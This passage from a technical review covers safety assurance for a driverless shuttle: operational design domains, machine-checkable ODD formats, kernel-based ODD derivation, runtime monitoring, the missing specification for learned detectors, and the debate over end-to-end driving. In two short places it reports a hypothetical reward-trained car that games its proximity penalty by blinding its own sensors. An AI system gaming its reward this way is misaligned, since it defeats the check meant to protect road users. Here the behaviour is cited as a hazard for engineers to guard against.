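A short ODD for the shuttle, with illustrative figures, might look like this:

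| Class | Attribute | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | The mapped 4 km route, 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. |
| Scenery | Roadworks | None that narrow the lane below 2.8 m |
| Environment | Rainfall | Up to 50 mm/h |
| Environment | Snow and ice | No snowfall, road surface at 3 °C or warmer |
| Environment | Light at street level | Any (below 10 lux counts as dark) |
| Environment | Radio link to the operator | Working |
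| Dynamic | Other road users | All |
| Dynamic | Shuttle's speed | Up to 30 km/h |

Two rules connect the rows:

- In the dark, with 8 mm/h of rain or more, the shuttle drives at no more than 20 km/h.
- In the dark, with 25 mm/h of rain or more, the shuttle is outside its ODD.

The temperature limit is a proxy for ice, which the shuttle cannot measure, so it also keeps the shuttle in the depot on dry, frosty mornings. Testers can run trials on both sides of each limit. ISO calls for these trials to include attempts to switch the system on outside its operational design domain, which the system should refuse.

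Without the two rules, the table would permit the shuttle to run in a cloudburst at ten on a November night. The rainfall row allows 25 mm/h because the shuttle can handle that much rain at noon, and the light row allows darkness because the shuttle can handle dry nights. Separate ranges permit every combination of their values, including the dangerous combination of heavy rain and darkness. The engineers could exclude that combination by tightening one of the ranges, but they would also exclude every cloudburst or every night. ISO therefore requires developers to state relations between attributes, and gives the example of a vehicle allowed 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain.

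Somebody has to discover these relations first. Twenty attributes make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and no team will test them all.

### Descriptions that a computer can check

ASAM, an industry body that standardises development and testing tools for cars, published version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). OpenODD provides a data model and exchange formats, so that a manufacturer can write an ODD as a text file and a test laboratory can read it as a spreadsheet. An ODD description consists of modular rules that include or exclude conditions. In an earlier concept paper, ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive and asks only that every attribute on the chosen list fall clearly inside or outside the ODD. It also proposes that safety engineers derive the situations for their hazard analysis from the same file, at least partly automatically.

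Pkl, Apple's language for configuring software, catches some mistakes while the engineer is still writing. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) turned the ISO vocabulary into templates with typed entries. Their template caps the speed limit at 30 km/h, and when they entered 31, Pkl reported an error on that line and did not produce the file. Lane width has a default, but the side of the road on which traffic drives has none, so the engineer must choose it. Defaults save work, but a reader can't tell whether anyone considered the value, so the researchers advise setting safety-critical values explicitly. They report that the approach only partly meets the need to trace each entry to its source, and that checks during driving still need to be developed.

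Relations between attributes need a more powerful check. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates an ODD into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make all the formulas true together. If it finds none for the ODD alone, the ODD is contradictory. Engineers can also add the current situation to check whether it fits the ODD. In a parking-assistant example, a space is unsuitable if it has a puddle or snow and also lies either on the hard shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The solver therefore rejects a snow-covered space on the hard shoulder, though this rule would allow either condition alone.

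A solver can choose any value for a missing input. If the shuttle's rain sensor fails and sends nothing, the solver can pick zero rainfall and report that the situation is within the ODD. The engineers have to treat a missing reading as outside the ODD, or check whether *every* possible reading would be permitted.

Rafie and colleagues ran 145 tests of the translation and checked up to 5,000 situations against descriptions with as many as 1,000 variables. The checking time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. These results concern only the translation and its speed, so a correctly translated file can still contain the wrong rain limit.

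### Deriving the region from data

If engineers can't work out the relations beforehand, they might recover them from records of operation. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) treat each record as a point with one coordinate per attribute. Their five-step procedure places a smooth bump, called a kernel, on every point and uses the overlapping bumps to define the ODD.

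1. Rescale the attributes to comparable ranges. Set some records aside at random for the last step, and merge those of the rest that the instruments could not tell apart. The *N* points that remain are the anchors.
2. Give anchor *i* the kernel αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σ²ᵢₖ), where *k* runs over the attributes. It equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away.
3. Combine the kernels into one affinity, α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)).
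4. Check the points known to lie outside the ODD. If any has an affinity above a chosen ceiling ξ, take the worst one, find the kernel that contributes most to it, and multiply that kernel's variances σ² by a fixed factor below 1. Repeat until every outside point is under the ceiling.
5. Compute the affinities of the records set aside and choose a threshold ζ that excludes no more than an agreed share of them. A condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity is at least ζ.

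The kernel widths in step 2 depend on the spacing of the data. Let d̃ be the median distance from an anchor to its nearest neighbour, and dᵢₖ the gap between anchor *i* and its neighbour along attribute *k*. Then σ²ᵢₖ = (κ − λ)·exp(−dᵢₖ/d̃) + λ, where κ = d̃² ln *N* and λ is a tiny fraction of κ that keeps the width above zero. Anchors close together get wide kernels that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated anchors get narrow ones.

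In step 5, with 99 records set aside and a 5 per cent limit on wrongful exclusions, the threshold is the fifth-lowest affinity. A new record from inside the ODD then has at most a 5 per cent chance of falling below it, provided the record comes from the same conditions as the old ones. Christensen and colleagues also prove that step 4 always ends.

Three records from the shuttle make an example small enough to compute by hand. Rain is measured from 0 (dry) to 1 (a cloudburst), and darkness from 0 (noon) to 1 (night). The shuttle has driven at noon in dry weather (0, 0), at noon in a cloudburst (1, 0) and at night in dry weather (0, 1). To shorten the arithmetic, all variances are 0.25, so each kernel is exp(−2r²) at distance *r*. The threshold is set at 0.5.

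A cloudburst at night, (1, 1), lies at squared distances of 2, 1 and 1 from the three records. The kernel values are 0.018, 0.135 and 0.135, so the affinity is 1 − 0.982 × 0.865 × 0.865 = 0.27. This places the cloudburst outside the operating conditions, whereas a separate range for each variable, drawn around the same three records, would have included it.

The engineers then test the shuttle in a cloudburst at night, find it unsafe and enter the condition as a known outside point with an affinity ceiling of 0.2. Its current affinity is 0.27, which is too high. The kernels for the cloudburst at noon and the dry night contribute equally, and the method's tie-breaking order selects the dry night. Halving that kernel's variance cuts its contribution from 0.135 to 0.018 and lowers the affinity to 0.17.

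| Condition | Affinity before | Affinity after |
|---|---|---|
| Half-strength rain at noon | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Dry dusk | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Half-strength rain at dusk | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Cloudburst at night | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The affinity for dry dusk falls, although nothing went wrong at dusk. The shuttle has never driven in rain at dusk, but that condition stays inside the operational design domain (ODD) because three neighbouring kernels overlap there.

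### How well the method worked

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on invented regions of known shape, with 1,000 anchors each. They measured the overlap between the derived and the true region, where 1 is a perfect match, and compared it with that of the convex hull, the shape a tight rubber band would make around the data. The kernels scored 0.86 and the hull 0.49 for a region made of two separate discs, and 0.78 and 0.34 for a banana shape. For a ring, the hull was marginally ahead, 0.90 to 0.89, because the hole is only a sixteenth of the disc and filling it in barely reduces the overlap. The hull's score would be about as high even if the hole contained the conditions in which the system crashes.

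Two standard statistical methods for estimating data density separated inside from outside points slightly better than the kernels did on all the two-dimensional shapes. The main argument for the kernels is that their result is reproducible. The same records give the same region regardless of their order, and an auditor can check this.

The method had trouble with more attributes. In a five-dimensional test with the threshold fixed at 0.5, it accepted 86 per cent of the points outside the region, because small contributions from distant kernels add up. For example, a thousand anchors that each contribute 0.001 together produce an affinity of 0.63. With calibrated thresholds, the method rejected at least 93 per cent of outside points in trials that included the five-dimensional region, but real descriptions have far more than five attributes.

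The aviation test used data for two experimental systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The vertical system advises climbing or descending, and the horizontal one advises turning. The vertical system had 622,110 anchors and the horizontal one had 385,925. More than 99 per cent of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. However, with a 10 per cent limit on wrongful exclusions, it recognised only 59 per cent of the vertical system's ODD and 46 per cent of the horizontal one's, because the records did not cover the rest.

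The first figure is less impressive than it looks because both reference ODDs were plain boxes, with a range for each attribute and no relations between them. Any region fitted closely around points inside a box will lie mostly inside the box, so the test barely addressed the problem the method is supposed to solve. In a further experiment that tested this problem more directly, Christensen and colleagues removed the cases in which the aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach, a combination that separate ranges cannot exclude. The convex hull still accepted 55 per cent of held-out points from the gap. The kernels accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent once they were given points outside the ODD.

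### Familiar, permitted and safe

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that records show only where a system has operated, so the derived ODD includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and leaves out harmless ones that don't. The calibration in step 5 doesn't help, because it limits how often the method excludes a safe condition but not how often it includes an unsafe one, which is the error that hurts people.

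The training distribution, meaning the mix of conditions in the images that trained the detector, is therefore a different thing from the ODD, and both differ from the region where the risk is acceptable. For the shuttle they might diverge like this:

| Condition | Well covered in training? | Inside the ODD? | Acceptable risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person crossing on a dry afternoon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
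| Person crossing against low sun | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person carrying a ladder | No | Yes | Yes, if tests confirm it |
| Dry summer morning at 5 a.m. | Yes | No | Yes |

Low sun is the dangerous condition in the table, because the detector can still miss people in low sun even when hundreds of training images show it. The condition in the last row is harmless, since only the timetable keeps the shuttle off the road then.

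Labelling records by outcome, so that "inside" means the shuttle drove there without trouble, also does not work when failures are rare. In an earlier example, the shuttle missed a pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters in heavy rain at night, a rate well over the risk threshold. A log of 10,000 such encounters has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no miss, and every encounter would then count as evidence that the condition belongs in the ODD.

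Unrecorded conditions are worse, because two situations with the same recorded values are the same point, however much they differ on the street. The shuttle's table has no attribute for the sun's direction, so driving into the sun and driving away from it are recorded identically. It also leaves out dark coats against a dark hedge, street lamps reflected in a wet road, and the hedge itself, which by August hides a child at the kerb. Collecting more data with the same attributes will not separate these cases. The coding of a recorded attribute can also mislead. The kernels for the horizontal aviation system treated bearings of 179 and −179 degrees as far apart, though they differ by only two degrees.

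### Working back from the causes

Engineers can use a causal model to justify listing an attribute before an accident shows that it matters. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, start from the hazard analysis of a driverless parking system. For a hazard such as failing to detect an obstacle, they identify the events that lead to it and those that follow from it. They trace each event back to measurable conditions through a fault tree, a diagram of which causes must combine to produce a failure. Detection depends on rain, fog, snow, lighting and the angle of the sun, while braking depends on speed and on whether the surface is wet, snowy or gravelly.

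Applying this to the shuttle would have produced the missing sun attribute. It would also separate rain's effect on the camera from its effect on braking, since a heated lens cover would fix the first but not the second. Records alone might show only that braking goes wrong more often when people carry umbrellas.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance then refine the limits by fitting decision trees, which split data by a series of thresholds, to simulated drives. Someone should read the resulting rules, as the printed ones show. One puts speeds above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another, for the same lighting, visibility and sun, puts speeds above about 57 km/h inside if there is little rain. A solver would find this contradiction. If the fog figure means visibility in metres, as it does in their table of attributes, then at higher speeds in more rain the rules put visibility of up to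 2.6 km inside the ODD and clearer air outside. A solver would not flag this, but an engineer with the causal diagram would, because no path in the diagram leads from thicker fog to better detection.

### Checking the conditions on the road

While driving, the vehicle has to compare the conditions around it, which ISO calls the current operational domain, with the ODD. ISO expects the vehicle to predict when it will reach an ODD boundary, early enough to slow down, hand over control or stop, but the standard doesn't include requirements for monitoring. The ODD description can include time limits, for instance by allowing heavy rain for up to two minutes.

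The simplest monitor checks the written rules. The kernel affinity could add an early warning, because it falls gradually as conditions become less familiar. Speed is not a great obstacle, since Christensen and colleagues evaluated 10,000 conditions against 600,000 anchors in about three seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. False alarms might be a greater problem. A shuttle that checks once a second makes 900 checks in a fifteen-minute run. If the monitor is allowed to wrongly exclude 1 per cent of conditions, it could in theory report that the shuttle has left its ODD nine times per run, even though nothing has changed. The engineers would have to make the monitor wait for several low readings in a row, which would delay the response to a real exit.

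Neither monitor shows when the detector is performing poorly on a particular scene. Engineers can estimate the model's uncertainty, for example by training several versions of the detector and measuring how often they disagree. This catches some unfamiliar sights in ordinary weather. But it can miss the worst case, in which every version fails to detect the pedestrian, so no box appears and there is no disagreement to measure. If heavy rain or low sun caused the miss, the conditions outside still provide a warning.

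Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each link carries a probability, to combine the conditions from the hazard analysis with evidence about the data, the model's robustness and the adequacy of the tests. As readings arrive, the network updates its estimate of how likely the detector is to work.

As an illustration, the shuttle's detector might find a person in time with a probability of 0.999 through a dry lens and 0.95 through a wet one, and heavy rain might wet the lens 40 per cent of the time. The estimated probability of finding a person in time in heavy rain is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.999 = 0.979. If a lens check finds no water, the estimate rises to 0.999. On a dry day, the estimate falls to 0.95 if a lorry has just sprayed the lens.

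The network also gives a variance for its estimate. This matters because an estimate of 0.99 is uncertain by about one percentage point either way after 100 tests, but by only about 0.1 points after 10,000. The variance covers only the uncertainty the engineers included in the network. If they left the lens out of the diagram, the estimate after the lorry has passed is 0.999, with a small variance.

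## Why a learned function lacks the specification the method assumes

Engineers can write the shuttle's operating conditions as statements a computer can check, such as "rainfall below 50 mm/h". They have no comparable specification of what the pedestrian detector should do with an image. ISO 26262 assumes that every piece of software has one, and much of the dispute about learned components is about how much the lack of one weakens the method.

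The case that it suffers badly has four steps:

1. A safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough, traces each hazard to a safety goal, each goal to requirements on the parts, and each requirement to what a part actually does.
2. To check the last link, engineers need a complete specification, which settles the right output for every input the part may receive.
3. They build a learned component from a training set, which gives the right output for a finite number of examples.
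4. The trace therefore breaks at the learned component, and nobody can show that the hazard is under control.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* reports that Spanfelner and colleagues found the assumption behind the second step in 2012, in the standard's V model, a diagram of the development process. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, refining the safety goals into software requirements, a design and finally code, and checking each stage against the one before. They then test the results, going up the right arm.

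A reviewer can trace each requirement on the shuttle's braking software down to the code. But the same safety goal also needs a requirement on the detector, such as "find every pedestrian within 40 m", and below that requirement there are only labelled images and a trained network.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) formally describe the difference between a specification and a training set. A component is a function *F* from inputs to outputs. A specification is a pair of conditions, *pre* and *post*, and *F* meets it if, for every input *I* that satisfies *pre*, the pair (*I*, *F*(*I*)) satisfies *post*. A complete specification permits exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one leaves some outputs open. A specification is valuable because it covers every legal input, including those nobody has seen. A training set is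 only a list of input-output pairs, and even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible versions. Most of these are noise, but nobody has a rule that identifies which ones.

A good score on the training images doesn't mend the trace, because it mainly shows that the training program worked.

Stricter development doesn't solve the problem either, and Khlaaf (2023) explains why in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. The standard's techniques assume that engineers determine what software does by how they design and write it. The design of a learned model determines only how it learns, and what it learns depends on the data. A team could apply every ASIL D technique to the detector's code, write the training program without error, and still produce a detector that misses people in low sun. Khlaaf still wants the code written properly,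 and cites a case in which a numerical error in the software around a model caused uncontrolled acceleration.

### How much of the software process is lost

ISO 26262 lists 83 software methods. Salay and Czarnecki assessed which of those for verification (checking the design and code) and testing (running the software) still work if engineers have no specification, and which still work if they have one but can't interpret the implementation. They gave double weight to methods that the standard highly recommends and averaged the scores over the four ASILs.

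| Handicap | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that recognises pedestrians has both handicaps. The table has no row for this combination, but a method that fails under either handicap also fails under both, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can remain. The scores count methods without weighting them by how many errors each one catches. Some of the losses are also harmless. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* found that about 40 per cent of the techniques for individual software units did not apply to learned components at all, and one of these was a ban on using the same variable name twice. It proposes that the standard specify techniques by their purpose, which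 for this ban is to make the software easier to understand.

### Recognising a pedestrian

People recognise pedestrians without effort, but the rule is hard to write down. Salay and Czarnecki propose that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very probably a pedestrian. This is a sufficient condition, but many pedestrians don't meet it, such as someone in a wheelchair. A shop-window mannequin does meet it, so they suggest a further rule about context. They also give a necessary condition, "less than 8 feet tall", since anything taller is very probably something else. The 2017 paper had put the limit at 9 feet, and a performer on stilts might exceed either limit.

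These rules also use terms that need defining. To apply the first condition, a program has to find legs in a grid of pixels, and "leg" is about as hard to define as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. A model built on a wire-frame sketch of the body avoids part of this problem, but engineers still have to train it partly from examples.

The first of three people on the shuttle's route is a woman who gets off her bicycle and wheels it over the crossing. Image labellers may disagree about whether she is a pedestrian or a cyclist, but only because nobody has told them how to label her. The engineers can settle this by adding a sentence to the labelling instructions.

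A man walks to the carnival dressed as a bear. Everyone who looks closely agrees that he is a person, but the engineers have no rule for reaching that answer from the pixels, because a costume can have any shape. Adding "including people in costume" to the requirement makes their intention clearer but doesn't give the computer a way to recognise such people. His case may therefore be impossible to specify, while the woman's was merely unspecified.

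The third person appears as a reflection in the glass of a bus shelter. The right answer is again clear, since there is nobody to brake for. But the image can be identical to one of someone standing behind the glass, and then neither a rule nor more training can tell them apart. The engineers need a second sensor, or several frames taken as the shuttle moves.

The evidence that nobody can fully specify what counts as a pedestrian is modest. Both papers cite research suggesting that people define categories only partly by rules and also need examples. This better supports the claim that nobody has a complete rule than the claim that none could exist. The difference matters when the team decides what to build, but hardly matters at release, because the rule is missing either way.

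Salay and Czarnecki propose a checkpoint for that decision, under which developers must use conventional programming if it can acceptably meet a safety requirement. Sometimes making the requirement stronger makes this possible. For example, every pedestrian is an obstacle, even one in a costume, so "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can be replaced with "detect obstacles within 10 metres". The first has no complete specification, but the second can have one, because radar and laser scanners with ordinary signal processing find solid objects.

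This is a good trade for the shuttle, but it has drawbacks. The shuttle needs 13 m to stop from its full speed of 30 km/h, so an obstacle detector with a range of 10 m would be enough at 20 km/h but not at full speed. The shuttle would also brake for an empty cardboard box, even with passengers standing. It could not tell a child at the kerb from a litter bin, although only the child might step into the road. The team would probably keep the learned detector and add the obstacle detector as a final safeguard.

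### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the wider problem the semantic gap, meaning the difference between what designers intend a system to do, often without spelling it out, and the explicit specification they build it from. They trace this gap to three causes.

The first is an environment too complex and changeable to describe in full. New kinds of vehicle appear on town streets, and people adapt to automated traffic. If pedestrians discover that the shuttle always stops, some will start walking out in front of it. A survey made before the service began could not have recorded this behaviour.

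The system is also complex and hard to predict. Burton and colleagues describe a network that gives an object in one video frame an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human viewer, it gives the object a 26 per cent probability of being a human and a 67 per cent probability of being a road sign. The requirements for the braking software have to cover such a sequence, but the person writing them may not know it can happen.

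The remaining cause is that decisions move from people to the machine. A bus driver who glances in the mirror and brakes more gently follows no written specification. When engineers remove the driver, they have to write down this and every other judgement the driver made, including what to do when no option is completely safe.

Machine learning accounts for only part of the gap. A shuttle with entirely hand-written software would also drive on the same changing streets without a driver. In a learned system, examples take the place of the missing rules, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty. Engineers no longer have to write down the intended behaviour, but they now have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches an unwritten intention.

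Developers can narrow the gap by restricting the vehicle to well-mapped streets, but this reduces the service. They can also confine learned components to limited tasks and cross-check them with other sensors, which adds parts and cost. If the town installed traffic lights that transmit their colour by radio, the vehicle would not need its camera to identify the colour.

### What survives without a complete specification

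The four-step argument proves less than it seems to, because the upper links of the trace don't depend on the detector's design. The shuttle's team could list the hazard "does not brake for a person" before choosing between a neural network and a laser scanner. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* reaches a similar conclusion about failures. Poor training sets and faulty learning algorithms occur only in machine learning, but they can only produce an incorrect output for some input, and most failures of ordinary software take the same form.

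Some hazards do depend on how the function came about, and a team that knew only its name and purpose could miss them. The same paper describes a hypothetical car trained by trial and error, with a penalty for driving too close to others. The car learns to avoid the penalty by exploiting a weakness in its sensors, so that they no longer register how close it is. The paper also warns of drivers who stop paying attention because the automation seems smarter than it is. Nothing has malfunctioned in that case, so the harm falls outside the definition of a hazard in ISO 26262.

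The second step of the argument is also too strong. For a safety case, the component only has to avoid dangerous errors, which doesn't require the right output every time. If the detector labels the woman with the bicycle a cyclist, the shuttle still brakes for her. Salay and Czarnecki point out that where only a detected object's position matters for safety, its label doesn't need the same rigour.

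Khlaaf warns of the opposite mistake, which is to call a system safe because it does what its makers intended. In one of the paper's examples, an automated car has to move into the correct lane before a turn, and it meets this requirement even if it cuts off a motorcyclist. A separate safety requirement forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if that would make anyone travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s². This is a partial specification of driving that an observer can check from outside, whether a person, a program or a network chose the manoeuvre.

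Salay and Czarnecki want developers to write the strongest partial specification they can for a learned component, and to add requirements on its data. Developers can then use the specification to choose training images, steer the training, check the finished model and monitor its outputs on the road.

Such constraints catch false detections much better than missed ones. Engineers can use the height limit to discard a "pedestrian" twelve feet tall, which prevents a false alarm and helps standing passengers. The limit is useless when the detector misses someone, because there is no box to measure. A sufficient condition would expose a miss, but it is subject to the grounding problem.

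Invariants come closer to a specification. An invariant is a change *g* to the input that must leave the output unchanged, so that *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every *I*. If the detector finds a person in a clear image but misses the same person when the engineers add snow, they have found a dangerous error without having to define a pedestrian. However, a detector that outputs "nobody" for every image satisfies every invariant, so the engineers still need some correct answers to start from.

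*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) uses a partial specification to formally verify a network that steers directly from camera images in poor visibility. It translates a physical disturbance into a set of possible inputs, over which a verification program can bound the steering command. It then uses the vehicle's dynamics to relate the bound for a single frame to continuous driving. In ordinary testing, engineers try separate conditions and have to repeat the whole campaign when they change a parameter, whereas this method can cover visibility conditions in which nobody has driven. However, it covers only the disturbances that the engineers have modelled, and a narrow bound is reassuring only if the network steers correctly in clear air.

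None of this makes the detector reliable enough for ASIL D by itself. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* considers better training data alone unlikely ever to reduce the error rate enough for a high ASIL. It recommends designing the system to handle errors, for example by training two recognisers on different data and treating disagreement between them as a sign of a possible miss. Another option is to let the learned component choose only among actions already known to be safe.

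### Rules from traffic law

Once the shuttle has detected someone at a crossing, its correct behaviour is much easier to specify, because traffic law already specifies part of it. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) turns rules from the German traffic code into an explicit behaviour specification, which it defines as a consistent set of requirements on the manoeuvres a vehicle may perform in stated conditions. It records the road, the people, the manoeuvres and the legal sources in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that a computer can reason with. The computer can check for contradictions, and a reader can trace each manoeuvre back to the rule behind it.

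Other researchers had already translated parts of the German rules directly into logic. The example that Salem and colleagues use throughout shows why this isn't enough. A vehicle has to stop for a pedestrian who wants to use a marked crossing, but somebody has to interpret the rule if the pedestrian crosses a little to one side of the markings. It can be reasonable to assume that an adult will let the vehicle pass first, but a child may believe they have right of way there too. The vehicle's passengers may want it to stop only when a collision is imminent, while pedestrians expect it to slow down early.

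The method leaves these choices to the developers but requires them to record their choices and assumptions. For the shuttle, the file might contain the assumption "adults wait if they are outside the markings". A reviewer can then ask how the shuttle is supposed to recognise an adult. Salem and colleagues, who developed the method, tried it on only two scenarios and found that the documented assumptions helped them identify and treat gaps in the specification. Still, developers have little else to use, because ISO 21448 requires them to look for such gaps but gives no guidance on how to specify behaviour.

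Traffic rules assume that pedestrians have already been identified. Planning software can follow the rule "Stop for a pedestrian at the crossing" only if it receives a box labelled "pedestrian". In the shuttle, this box separates the detector from the planning software, so the engineers can measure the detector's error rate and check the planning software against written rules. Many newer vehicles have no such boundary between detection and planning.

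### One network from camera to brakes

In end-to-end driving, a single network turns sensor data directly into steering, acceleration and braking. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* advised in 2017 that the standard should not encourage this approach. ISO 26262 relies on a stable hierarchy of components, each with its own function, which people can understand and check separately. An end-to-end network may develop something like a pedestrian detector during training, but retraining on slightly different data can change this structure arbitrarily. The requirement "find every pedestrian within 40 m" would have no component to apply to. In some cases, the training set would also need to be exponentially larger.

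Much of the industry went ahead with learned driving anyway. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) treats version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as the turning point. In that version, one network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written driving code. The paper describes a common two-phase method for training such networks. The network first learns to imitate competent human drivers. It is then trained on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, and is rewarded for larger safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions.

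Recorded human driving is a poor substitute for a specification in rare situations, because it contains few examples of them and people react to them inconsistently. A reward function is closer to a specification, because developers have to state what they want. But it scores outcomes without specifying the right action, and a system can exploit a badly designed one, as the car did when it stopped sensing how close things were. Nebot and Berrio Perez acknowledge that reward design and simulator realism limit the safety gains.

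They also report that end-to-end systems have begun to surpass modular ones in driving performance and comfort. Much of the experience with end-to-end systems comes from cars whose driver watches the road and can take over, and Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin began in June 2025 with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Such results provide little evidence of how the network would drive with nobody to correct it.

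By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. In the blog post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo rejects pure end-to-end designs because it is hard to understand how they reach decisions. It adds a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end designs fall short of the safety Waymo requires for an operation of its size. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its head start. The blog post doesn't include a test comparing the two designs, so outsiders have to weigh Waymo's experience against its commercial interest.

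The two camps differ less than this exchange suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) explains that the company trains its model end to end, with corrections passing through all its parts, but that the model also outputs explicit objects and road features that other software can check. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the model learns to represent each object as a list of numbers instead of attributes that a programmer chose. A checker can therefore verify that the object list contains a pedestrian, but the plan may also depend on numbers that no engineer can interpret.

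NVIDIA runs a safety-certified perception and planning system alongside an end-to-end one in the same vehicle, and GM's *Compound AI* (2026) argues for a structured approach between modular and pure end-to-end designs.

Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, thinks such hybrids often combine the worst of both approaches or just add cost. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall calls it naive to expect an intelligent machine to be so interpretable that someone can point to the line of code behind an outcome. But Kendall doesn't expect more data alone to eliminate errors, and wants an architecture that supports "a robust behavioral safety case", an argument for safety based on how the vehicle drives.

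Under this position, the trace stops at the level of the whole vehicle, so the argument below that level depends on evidence from driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a certain kind of crash happens less than once in 100 million miles, a developer needs about 300 million miles of driving without one. After retraining, the developer also has to explain why miles driven by the old network count as evidence for the new one.

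Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, explain that fixed interfaces in modular designs let developers assure each module separately and replace one without assuring the whole system again. They expect this advantage to shrink. A good plan depends on what other road users will do, which depends in turn on what the vehicle does, so newer designs pass information both ways between prediction and planning. This loop can behave badly even if every value that crosses an interface is permissible.

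The safety researcher Philip Koopman expects the drift towards end-to-end driving to continue. In Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, he suspects that Waymo is under strong pressure to switch, and thinks the question is "more likely to be when, rather than if". Assurance methods haven't kept up, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most published work offers better benchmark results instead of formal guarantees. It predicts that practical systems will need a mechanism that monitors or restricts the learned planner while the vehicle drives, much like the set of safe actions proposed in 2017.

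Such a mechanism restores a specification for part of the system, because engineers can write down speed limits, minimum distances and traffic rules. It still needs data on where people are. If the shuttle's checker relied on the same camera as the driving network, it would approve a path through a person standing against the low sun, because the person would be missing from its data. With a laser scanner that detects solid objects, the checker could reject that path, and the engineers could specify what counts as a solid object.

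## Finding the hazards of a learned component

Engineers can't completely specify a pedestrian detector, but they can still work out how it might hurt someone. They list the hazards of the whole vehicle, then look for the possible causes of each one, including errors by the detector. Publications on automated driving often don't distinguish between these two tasks, although a method that suits one may not help much with the other.

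### Hazards seen from outside the vehicle

The usual way to find hazards is to combine every malfunction with every driving situation, which becomes unmanageable when a vehicle drives itself. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) did this for a driverless vehicle that shields roadworks on the hard shoulder. With 37 malfunctions and 108 scenes, it produced more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Automatic filtering still left 750 for experts to read.

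Many of these scenarios look the same from outside the vehicle. A wrong map position, a bad plan and a defective wheel can all make a vehicle cross the centre line. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* therefore replaces the 37 malfunctions with six deviations in the vehicle's motion that cover all of them. The vehicle fails to accelerate, brake or turn when it should, or it does one of these when it shouldn't.

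The paper's example is a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction on a two-lane town road and waits at the centre line. The car should slow down, keep to the far side of its lane and pass. It endangers the pedestrian if it speeds up, veers towards them or doesn't slow down. Braking sharply or veering into something at the roadside endangers its passengers. This list doesn't depend on the kind of detector, so the engineers can write it before choosing one.

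However, the list no longer connects a hazard to the functions that might cause it, so the engineers have to restore these links afterwards. The list also covers only the scenarios that somebody selected.

### Three ways to search for causes

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system and assumes that trouble begins when one of them fails. The US military developed it in 1949, and Ford later adapted it for cars. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes four stages: listing the ways each part can fail, establishing the causes and effects, ranking the failures by risk, and acting on the worst. One entry for the shuttle might be that the camera image freezes, so anyone who steps into the road afterwards doesn't appear in it.

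A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what flows between the parts of a system and uses guide words to consider how that flow could go wrong. Here, the detector sends a list of boxes to the planning software, and the engineers ask what happens if a box is absent, late or wrong. They need only a rough idea of what the flow should have been, such as one box for each person, in the right place and in time.

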